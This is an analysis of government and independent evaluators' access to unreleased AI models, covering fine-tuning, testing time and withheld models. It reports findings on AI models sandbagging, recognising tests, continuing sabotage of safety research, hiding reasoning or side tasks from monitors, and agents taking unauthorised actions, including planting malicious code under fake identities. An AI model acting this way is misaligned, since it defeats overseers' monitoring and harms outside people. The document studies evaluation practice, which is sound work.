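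Before putting a new model on the EU market, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test it, in addition to their own staff. They don't need external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no one qualified. In the second case, they must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

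An "independent external" evaluator must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The British and American institutes seem to meet these conditions. But the company appoints its evaluators, and the Code doesn't require it to choose a government body. The Code binds the developers who have signed it, but gives neither institute any rights.

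Fine-tuning appears in the chapter as a technique that evaluators might use:

- In the appendix on elicitation, signatories undertake to use techniques at least at the state of the art to reduce the risk of underestimating a model or of missing sandbagging. The examples include fine-tuning, along with prompt engineering, scaffolding, tools and more computing time at the point of use.
- In the appendix on mitigations, signatories undertake to test whether their safeguards hold up under adversarial pressure, for example against "fine-tuning attacks", in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals.

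The appendix on resources lists the access evaluation teams should get, and does not include fine-tuning. Signatories must provide "adequate access", including, as appropriate, access to the model's activations, its gradients (the directions of change that training would follow), its logits (raw scores for each possible next token), its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". External evaluators are entitled to adequate access on the same basis. The list is strange from a tester's point of view, because a company that exposes gradients opens up much more of its model than one that accepts a file of examples for fine-tuning, yet reading gradients does not let a tester update the weights.

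There is a fairly good argument that the Code requires fine-tuning access in some cases anyway. Access must be adequate for the evaluations described in the appendices, and those evaluations must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Signatories must also match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. A well-funded group that stole the weights could fine-tune the model, so an evaluator who can't would fall short in that scenario. The glossary also supports the argument, since it defines "including" as introducing a minimum, non-exhaustive list.

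A company's lawyer could respond that fine-tuning is only an example of a suitable technique. The company's own staff could do the training and let the outsiders test the result, or the outsiders could concentrate on scenarios in which nobody can retrain the model. The chapter also lets a company consider the security risks of deeper access, and the drafters left fine-tuning off the access list even though they mentioned it in two appendices. So the Code gives evaluators a better basis for requesting fine-tuning access than the British documents do, but it doesn't clearly oblige a signatory to grant it.

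The chapter is more specific about time. Evaluation teams must have enough time to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues at one point describe this figure as a requirement, which is slightly too strong, because a company could argue for less time in a particular case. Four working weeks would cover the institute's light and standard tiers with some room for training, but actual testing windows have often been much shorter.

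After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest mitigations. This requirement doesn't mention fine-tuning either. Companies may store and analyse the evaluators' results to assess and mitigate systemic risk, but they may not train models on the test inputs or outputs without permission. Before release, the rule is stricter because companies may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without permission. This resembles the no-logging guarantee that the British institute wanted. It's unclear whether a file of training examples counts as an input to a test run.

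The Code may also produce better records of the access testers get. Each signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on its model that describes the access and other resources external evaluators received. The public gets at most a summary, but European officials might already know whether a company let outsiders fine-tune an unreleased model.

### Three levels of access

The Code's central word is "appropriate", which the European Commission's chapter defines loosely. An appropriate measure may follow best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues class access to the model itself as black-box, grey-box or white-box. They combine these classes with information and time into three Access Levels, and match each level to one of the Code's three standards.

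| Level | Access to the model | Information for the evaluator | Time | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, written reasoning and filters on or off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | AL1 plus unfiltered fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how the model picks its words | Substantial, such as detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
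| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to internals and fine-tuning with a custom loss function | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative | A release decision that depends on the evaluation |

Fine-tuning begins at AL2, which Charnock and colleagues consider "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They think its security risks are manageable if the weights stay behind an API and the evaluators sign confidentiality agreements. They acknowledge that fine-tuning can produce knowledge about harmful capabilities and ways around safeguards, which would help an attacker if it leaked. A company would also need staff to set up and supervise the access. They point out that evaluators usually need more time to take advantage of each additional form of access.

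Their claim that AL2 is already the state of the art is less well supported. Their evidence is that companies have previously provided supervised fine-tuning on custom datasets, for which they cite a 2023 OpenAI source. Elsewhere they describe the same source as information on access methods available to the public. The precedent therefore seems to be a commercial service for released models, whereas AL2 would give an outside evaluator unfiltered fine-tuning and, in the cases relevant here, would do so before release. They acknowledge that they relied on public information about current practice and that the Code is open to interpretation.

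AL1 is hard to reconcile with the Code for a different reason. Charnock and colleagues treat it as the minimum that signatories must offer, because companies now commonly allow black-box testing. But the Code sets the standard for elicitation at the state of the art or better, and defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Published research on fine-tuning could count towards that forefront even if no company had ever let an outsider train an unreleased model. Best practice is whatever providers accept among themselves as best, so if it were the test for access, developers could keep fine-tuning out of the minimum by continuing not to offer it.

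## What access the published evaluations report

None of the evaluations in the table below describes an institute training an unreleased model. The testers prompted the models, gave them tools and read their outputs. By 2026 the British institute could also read models' full reasoning, switch off developers' filters, and get token probabilities from one model through a non-public interface.

The evidence comes from the institutes' own reports and from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Both are written mainly to report results, so they often leave out the terms of access. "Not stated" means that the term can't be determined from the account of that particular test.

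| Model and date | Institute | Version supplied | Safeguards | Reasoning or internals seen | Training by the testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | US and UK | Pre-release version | Presumably on for the safeguard tests, otherwise not stated | Ordinary output, including written reasoning | None in the stated procedure |
| o1, December 2024 | US and UK | Early pre-release version | Some of the planned mitigations missing | Transcripts of attempts | None in the stated procedure |
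| Anthropic and OpenAI models, 2025 (UK institute's statement) | US and UK | Not stated | Non-public details shared with the testers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5, cyber tests, June 2026 | UK | Early checkpoints | Apparently off | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5, safeguard tests, June 2026 | UK | Launch version of the cyber safeguards | On | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5, misalignment tests, June 2026 | UK | Pre-release checkpoint | Not stated | Full reasoning and the probabilities of certain tokens | Not stated |
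| Claude Mythos 5, monitorability tests, June 2026 | UK | Pre-release checkpoint | Not stated | Full reasoning | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber tests after launch, July 2026 | UK | Not stated | Cyber filters off | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, monitorability tests, September 2026 | UK | Not stated | Not stated | Raw reasoning | Not stated |

The last column is more informative for 2024 than for later years. In 2024 the institutes described their procedure step by step, and no step changed a model's weights. The later entries are based on much shorter summaries of findings, so the testers could have done a training run without mentioning it.

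### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024 the two institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI, jointly tested two models before release. Their first joint report covers the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. The second (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests of biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and for Sonnet they also tested safeguards. They gave the developers their initial findings before release but did not judge whether either model was safe to release. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings on Sonnet.

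Both tests took place during what the institutes call a limited period of access. For Sonnet, they worked like this:

1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a development set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for anything that might have held the model back.
2. They changed prompts and test environments to fix the problems they found.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results and wrote their report, correcting a few faulty test tasks along the way.

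With o1, some problems remained after the first full run. Staff went back to the development tasks, reduced the number of faults, and ran everything again. They were using the dev/test split that UK AISI recommends for elicitation generally. They could have used the development tasks to tune weights as well as prompts.

For many tests, the institutes turned the model into an agent. Their scaffold sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools, and a record of the steps so far. It converted the model's reply into a command, ran the command in an isolated environment, and added the result to the record. This repeated until the model finished or used up its allowance. The tools included a Linux command line, a Python interpreter and, for hacking tasks, Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software.

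All of this takes place outside the model. The testers only needed to send and receive text, and the models already had a standard interface for using tools. A customer with an ordinary API account could have built much the same thing, but only after release.

Tailoring the tests to one model made comparison harder, even without training. The institutes had particularly optimised their agents for the new and old versions of Sonnet, so the other models may have done worse partly because nobody had adapted the software to them. US AISI and UK AISI defend this as the cautious choice for testing whether a new model is much more dangerous than existing ones. They also warn that it can produce arbitrary differences, especially small ones, between models.

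### What the o1 testers could not settle

The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. An agent with these problems can have the right plan for breaking into a server and still fail because the scaffold can't turn its reply into a command. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple mechanisms for recovering from errors. All the published o1 results come from tests run with these changes.

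US AISI's main hacking test was Cybench, a public set of 40 problems from four professional-level competitions. Solving a problem means breaking into something deliberately vulnerable and retrieving a hidden string called a flag. Each model had ten attempts at each problem, with up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 18 of the problems (45%) at least once, compared with 14 (35%) for the best reference model.

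A gap of four problems is small. By the formula in the o1 report (the standard deviation across tasks divided by the square root of one less than the number of tasks), each of these percentages has a standard error of about 8 points. Since all the models attempted the same problems, the comparison is somewhat more reliable than two separate errors of 8 points would suggest. But US AISI and UK AISI note that the error bars don't show how much the results might change with a different agent design. For a model that struggled with its tools, this could easily be the larger uncertainty.

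Across ten attempts at each of 40 problems, o1 succeeded 35% of the time, or about 140 times in 400. It solved 18 of the problems at least once, succeeding on roughly 78% of its attempts at those, and never solved the other 22. If every attempt at every problem had had an independent 35% chance of success, o1 would have had about a 99% chance (1 − 0.65¹⁰) of solving any given problem within ten attempts. Another ten attempts would therefore probably have added little. It remained unclear whether the 22 unsolved problems were beyond o1 or whether it kept making mistakes with its tools.

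The institutes wrote that a version of o1 "better optimized for tool use might exhibit better performance on many evaluations", and that they made no claims about other versions.

UK AISI's results are consistent with a tool-use problem, though they don't establish one. The institute ran 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private, again with ten attempts each. At the easier level, which it calls "technical non-expert", o1 solved 79% and the best reference model 90%. At the next level, "cybersecurity apprentice", both solved 46%. A model that leads on competition problems but falls behind on easier ones may be losing points for reasons other than a lack of hacking skill. The pattern could also be due to chance or to a difference between the two sets of tasks.

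A tester could have used fine-tuning to find out fairly directly how much ability o1's tool-calling fault had hidden. She could have collected a few hundred correctly formatted tool calls from harmless tasks, such as sorting files or drawing charts, trained o1 on them, and run the 40 problems again. If the score had risen to 60%, the fault had hidden a good deal of ability. Because the training examples contained nothing about hacking, it would be hard to object that she had taught the model to hack. Reinforcement learning on the unsolved problems looks less promising, since o1 had failed all ten attempts at each.

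Fine-tuning was arguably unnecessary for testing o1. Rewriting a prompt is quicker than preparing a training run, and OpenAI could fix the fault before release, making any result from the early version out of date. The institutes also had cheaper options left. They spent significantly less on running the models than a person would have cost for the same tasks, and they note that more attempts or different agent designs might have raised the scores. Anyone who thinks the 2024 tests lacked fine-tuning above all has to explain why it should have come before these other options.

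In both reports, the institutes list things that would support firmer conclusions: a longer testing period, greater resources, more agent designs, and monitoring of the released model under realistic conditions. They don't list training, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't want it, because UK AISI published its request for a fine-tuning API in the same month that Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet. In the Sonnet report, the institutes also say they planned more extensive tests after release, "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies".

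The o1 version that US AISI and UK AISI tested lacked some of the mitigations planned for the public version, but that doesn't establish that it was a helpful-only model. The institutes don't specify in their account of the method whether the missing mitigations were filters, refusal training or both. OpenAI may have left them out to help the testers, or may not have finished them.

### Safeguard testing in 2025

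By September 2025 the institutes had more than early API access. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, alongside its American counterpart, by then renamed CAISI. UK AISI's specialists in attacking machine-learning systems looked for weaknesses in the companies' safeguards, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. According to UK AISI, both companies provided "in-depth model access", including non-public tooling and details of how their safeguards worked.

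Such details save testers time. A tester who knows that one filter checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer can examine each separately, whereas an outsider sees only that something blocked the request. But having these details doesn't imply that testers could alter the model itself. "Non-public tooling" is vaguer. It could include an internal training interface, but it could equally mean a dashboard that shows which filter was triggered.

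The statement also doesn't say whether the models had been released. Finding weaknesses in safeguards is useful before and after launch, and the companies may have wanted help at both stages.

### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, is probably the fullest public record of the access a developer gave an institute. The two products share the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra filters for general release, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic reproduced several statements of the UK institute's own conclusions, so much of the information about access comes from the testers.

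For its hacking tests, the institute received early checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Anthropic let it choose what to test. Anthropic writes in the introduction to its hacking chapter that it obtained all the chapter's Mythos 5 results through the API with safeguards off. This seems to include the institute's results, though the institute doesn't mention it.

The institute tested Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. On one, it completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, matching Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had already reported that the earlier model was a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Mythos 5 made only limited progress on a simulated industrial control system, where Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten attempts. As with o1, the low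 score left the testers unsure what the model could do, and they drew no strong conclusion from it. The first remedy they named was a larger token allowance, which they thought would probably improve performance.

The institute had deeper access for its misalignment tests, which examined whether Mythos 5 would sabotage AI safety research if it worked as a research agent inside a company. The institute had access to the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and to a non-public API that reported the probabilities the model gave to certain tokens.

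The institute used those probabilities in new methods for making test scenarios more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The methods had mixed success. In the main evaluation, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test. But when the testers asked it to distinguish real deployment data from synthetic copies, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview.

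In another version of the test, the institute gave Mythos 5 a record in which the model appeared to have begun sabotaging the research. It actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, against 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for two other Claude models. The testers had to write the model's supposed actions, and in some cases its reasoning, into the record. That gives a tester considerable control over what a model does next, but it changes only the text the model reads, not its weights.

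In June 2026, the institute had access to an unreleased model's token probabilities, which is at least part of grey-box access under Charnock and colleagues' scheme. There is no sign that the institute could train an unreleased model.

Anthropic also writes that its outside evaluators test different versions of a model, which may include one without "harmlessness training". Such a version is close to a helpful-only model, but the institute's statements don't specify whether it received one. Even a helpful-only model may not remove every obstacle to testing. In its own biology tests, Anthropic found that the helpful-only Mythos 5 still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

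The institute tested the final launch version of Fable 5's hacking safeguards and was still working on them when the model came out. These tests covered the filters around the product, so fine-tuning the model would have added little.

### How much a better prompt changed

One result on Mythos 5 shows that an ordinary test can badly underestimate a model's control over its chain of thought. A model that can follow an instruction such as "do not use this word in your reasoning" might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, and people who monitor that reasoning would then miss them.

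For an earlier model, Anthropic had tested this ability with the prompt from the original research paper. The UK institute warned that the prompt could understate the ability, and shared one it had tuned. When Anthropic compared the two prompts on several models at high reasoning effort, Mythos 5 gained more from the tuned prompt than any other model. In the institute's tests at maximum effort, Mythos 5 followed the constraints 64% of the time, Mythos Preview 78% and Claude Opus 4.8 30%. The institute found that optimising the prompt made a large difference for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 but not for Mythos Preview.

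Anthropic found something similar in a test where the model has to carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. An optimised addition to the prompt raised Mythos 5's success rate from near zero to 9.2%.

This result supports both sides of the argument over fine-tuning access. A sceptic can point out that the testers found a large hidden ability just by using a better prompt, so a developer might ask them to exhaust prompting before requesting deeper access. But they found it only because somebody happened to try another prompt, and the gain varied so much between models that nobody could have predicted its size. A tester who had used only the original prompt would have had no warning that her figure was far too low. Training the model on examples of successful control would have given her a second estimate that depended much less on the prompt's wording. The institute listed "limited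 elicitation of model and monitor capabilities" among the weaknesses of its tests.

Neither result involves hacking or biology, so neither shows that the institute's hacking scores for Mythos 5 were too low by a similar amount.

### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of reading a model's reasoning

The UK institute also examined whether people could monitor GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the institute ran four evaluations that did not use agents. In one, Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. The institute estimated Astra's "time horizon" on these problems at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but noted that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. In another, Astra obeyed constraints on its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared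 with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute assessed Astra's raw reasoning and found it compressed but generally understandable. Its access seems to have been more limited for monitoring its own hacking evaluations, where it had intended to use summaries of the reasoning. The user API did not provide these summaries consistently, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated hacking runs. The institute had limited time and did not complete its agent-based tests.

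Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main alternatives to training for a tester who suspects sandbagging, because a model that plans to underperform might write the plan down. OpenAI tested this on Astra by telling it to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model then read the reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's under the same instruction.

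OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret. Astra was acting under instruction, so the experiment shows what it can do but gives no evidence that it sandbags of its own accord. The result still makes access to the full chain of thought less valuable than it was a generation earlier. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on the model writing down what it intends, though whether training recovers a hidden ability needs to be tested.

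### Switching off the filters

UK AISI explains in its *Incident Report* on a hacking evaluation in July 2026 that, as a "trusted testing partner", it can disable developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking. The models tested included Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had both already launched, so the evaluation isn't an example of pre-release testing. UK AISI and OpenAI both say that GPT-5.6 Sol's filters were disabled to measure the model's underlying capability.

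This arrangement answers the institute's 2024 request to be able to turn safeguards on and off, but not its request for fine-tuning.

The July evaluation also shows why a developer might hesitate to go further. The institute ran 122 attempts with seven models and deliberately let the agents use the live internet. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to get it approved. A human maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and promised tighter network controls and live monitoring.

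These agents had not received any extra training from the institute. An agent fine-tuned on hacking would need at least as much containment, and probably more if the training had worked. A developer could reasonably ask for proof of the new controls before agreeing to such training. But the failures the institute describes, open internet access and no monitoring built to watch the runs in real time, were faults in the test environment, so they aren't an argument against training in a properly isolated one.

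### Deeper access without reported training

A critic could fairly call the 2024 access shallow. Apart from o1's missing mitigations, a paying customer could have done nearly everything in the stated procedures, and the institutes' main privilege was doing it early. By June 2026 the UK institute had early checkpoints, full reasoning and selected token probabilities from a model that the public could not yet use. Some of the apparent change may come from better reporting, because in 2024 the institutes described their methods but said little about the terms of their access. But an ordinary customer would at least not have had the non-public API.

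The institute may also have trained one of these models without reporting it. Its statements in the system cards are short and focus on findings, and a developer might not want the public to know how its model behaved after retraining. This seems unlikely for the Mythos 5 tests that Anthropic describes, because the institute reported reasoning settings, full chain-of-thought access and the source of its token probabilities. Fine-tuning would have affected the meaning of its results far more than any of these, and a careful tester would have had to say whether a score came from the original model or a retrained one. The 2025 statement is too brief to support the same inference.

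OpenAI's description of its capability tests for Astra also suggests that no outside partner fine-tuned the model. OpenAI lists scaffolding and prompting among the elicitation methods it used. It warns that its results are a lower bound, and that "additional prompting or fine-tuning" could bring out behaviour beyond what appeared in its own tests or those of its outside partners. This may be a standard caution that OpenAI would attach to any results, but it would be odd if one of those partners had just fine-tuned the model.

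## Short testing windows and models withheld from testers

No published agreement guarantees either institute a minimum time with an unreleased model, and the few testing windows of known length lasted about a week, which is enough for one or two quick training runs at most. A developer can also withhold a model entirely. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back further models until American officials had reviewed them.

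### How long testers get

In both joint reports of late 2024, the two institutes wrote that they had limited time and that more time would have supported firmer conclusions. This is the most reliable kind of evidence on the subject because the testers published it under their own names, but they did not say how many days they had. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, Charnock and colleagues give second-hand figures of "1 week" in one place and "less than a week" in another. Even a full week is only five working days, a quarter of the 20 that the EU Code gives as an example.

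The AI Security Institute said in October 2024 that it allocates its time by testing in tiers, moving to the next tier only if the current one turns up something surprising or worrying.

| Tier | When the institute uses it | What its staff do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | As a first look for possible concerns | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
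| Standard | When light tests suggest a relevant rise in capability | Manual elicitation, new attack strategies, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | After a significant jump in capability or a worrying standard test | Full expert probing, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

If "several" means at least three, a model that triggers all three tiers needs five to seven weeks of testing. A one-week window covers only the light tier, and only if the checks and the report go quickly. The institute wrote that light tests have low accuracy and give little confidence that they have found the most advanced capabilities. It reserved "meaningful conclusions" for the standard tier. Tailored elicitation, and so presumably training, would also begin at that tier. A tester with one week would therefore have to report to the developer before reaching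 the stage where she might train the model.

The institute called these tiers a work in progress and its "ideal end state", so actual practice may have been looser. Separate teams could also run two tiers at once, but the institute tests many models. In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that it had tested over 30 models since November 2023, according to Parallel Parliament. That is about one every three and a half weeks, counting models tested after release, so few of them can have had anyone working on them for seven weeks.

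To save time, the institute's staff write, review and approve their experiments before a model arrives. They also draft the report, including the form of the headline claims they expect to make. They can't tune the final prompts, tool set-ups and settings until they have the model. For fine-tuning, they would also need the model for trial runs to set the size of each training step and the number of passes through the data.

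The testing windows for 2026 models are hard to establish. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model in April, but testing may well have started before the announcement. The institute was the only government body outside the US with access. It was still testing Claude Fable 5's hacking safeguards when that model came out, and it did not finish its agent-based tests of GPT-6 Astra, so time was evidently still a problem despite better access to models' reasoning.

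The American institute may get longer, because President Trump's executive order of June 2026 allows the government 30 days with a new model, or about 21 working days. But late that month OpenAI executives said in a briefing that no such voluntary framework existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. In September the administration was still declining to publish its framework, despite written requests from organisations on the left and the right, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether American testers get the 30 days.

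### Training a model in a week

Suppose a tester has a fine-tuning API, a file of training examples and five working days. On Monday she tests the original model. On Tuesday she reads its failed attempts and adjusts the examples. She submits the training job on Wednesday, reruns the test on Thursday and writes her report on Friday.

If the model's score on fresh tasks rises from 30% to 60%, the tester knows that the retrained model can do these tasks, however clumsy the training was, and she can raise her estimate of what someone able to retrain it could achieve. If the score stays at 30%, she has learned much less. The model may really be that limited, but the training steps may also have been too small, or the examples may have been in a format that suited the previous model better. To find out, she would have to vary the settings and train again, and preferably show that the same procedure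 can teach the model something it is known to be able to learn, but a week is too short for any of this.

A short testing window weakens negative results most, and those results matter most to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release. If a tester had time for only one hurried run and reported that "fine-tuning did not reveal further capability", the statement would be true, but it might reassure the developer and the public far more than a single run justifies.

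It would help if the institute practised on the developer's previous model, found settings that work and reused them on the new one. If the new model is similar, a week might then be enough for a respectable supervised fine-tuning run. Practice would help less if the new model behaves differently from its predecessors, as o1 did. Its testers had to spend part of their limited testing period getting its tool calls to work.

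Reinforcement learning is much harder to fit into a short testing window, because the model has to attempt the tasks during training and the attempts are getting longer. In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break in, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to a single fast run.) A tester can run many attempts at the same time, but has to run the rounds of training one after another, because each round starts from the weights the last one produced.

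In the simplest setup, the training program waits for a full attempt before every update. If training took 20 updates, a fairly low number chosen for illustration, GPT-6 Astra would need 20 × 42.6 = 852 hours, or about five weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra would need nearly 13 days. Both figures are optimistic because they use the median attempt time, and half of all attempts take longer. The tester could instead train on shorter tasks, such as breaking into one machine rather than a whole network. That would be a sensible compromise, but it might not teach the model to plan across a long attack, which is much of what a test like Zero Energy measures.

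Testers run short of time on tests like this even when they don't train the model. The network took five months to design, build and secure. The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and said that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve them. All three, like training, would take more of the testers' time.

### Missing access before September 2026

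Complaints about missing access began soon after the UK institute was founded. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused access, and said that a refusal would break the agreement made at the Bletchley summit.

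A parliamentary committee's report is fairly strong evidence of the gap in access. The accusation of a broken promise is weaker, because the Bletchley statement contains no promise of access. The committee's finding also doesn't contradict the institute's statements in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing and in May that leading companies were engaging with it. Presumably some developers had cooperated and others had not.

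The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned the voluntary arrangement more generally that May. It pointed out in a blog post, described in Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, that the government's testers can gain access only if companies agree.

By 2026 a company's agreement was no longer always enough to guarantee testers access. On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. On its face the directive also covered British testers. Anthropic cut off all its customers because sorting them would have been difficult, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful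 of organisations with access to both models before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). The minister's statement is good evidence of access before launch, but it doesn't establish what the testers could still use that day. By July they were running Mythos 5 again.

Narayan defended voluntary testing that summer but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

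### The autumn of 2026

Some of what the press reported that autumn has a named official behind it, and some rests on anonymous briefings.

| Claim | Who stands behind it | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| The UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | The institute's director, in a letter | Named official |
| It tested GPT-6 Astra before release | The director, and OpenAI's system card | Named official and signed report |
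| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | One American and one British official | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of this request | Nobody on the record | Press inference |
| The companies also withheld the models they launched on 22 September | Nobody on the record | Press inference |
| The US dropped its request | A newspaper report, partly supported by Narayan | Press report and named official |
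| The institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | Narayan | Named official |

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given the model to the UK institute, although comparable American organisations had it, and that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the story without independently verifying it. Better evidence soon came from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, who wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had "made clear" at the time of release that no organisation outside the US had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter.

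De Zoete may have been replying to a complaint about scheduling a meeting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained on 7 September that the institute had taken until that week to confirm a meeting his committee requested in July. He asked for a date when Parliament was sitting and didn't mention access to models.

It is still unclear why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute was able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also limited that model to selected American organisations after a government review. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release two days after Mythos 5.1. A Cabinet Office spokesperson cited Astra as proof that the institute was still at work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to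 Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

A possible explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an unnamed senior American official told Politico the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI each declined to comment to one of the two outlets. The Reuters version in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), attributes the American reasoning to Politico's report, so it doesn't independently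 confirm that reasoning.

The request itself is fairly credible because its sources are two anonymous officials from different governments. The claim that it applied to "every" new model is harder to reconcile with the British getting Astra, unless American testers had already finished with that model. In that case, the policy delayed British access rather than banning it. A delay would still reduce testing time, because the second tester gets only the time that the first one leaves. If a developer planned to launch a model six weeks after finishing it and the Americans used their full 30 days, the UK institute would have 12 calendar days.

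The American reviewers may not be quick either. In April 2026, their much smaller center lost a new director within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published in Broadband Breakfast.

ITPro's subheading overstated the evidence by describing the news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company confirmed that it had withheld these models, and the article itself includes the qualifier "if confirmed". Mythos 5.1 remains the only refusal from that autumn sourced to a named official.

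### The reversal and what is known since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan gave the story some official support the next day, saying in a London speech that Britain had been working closely with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

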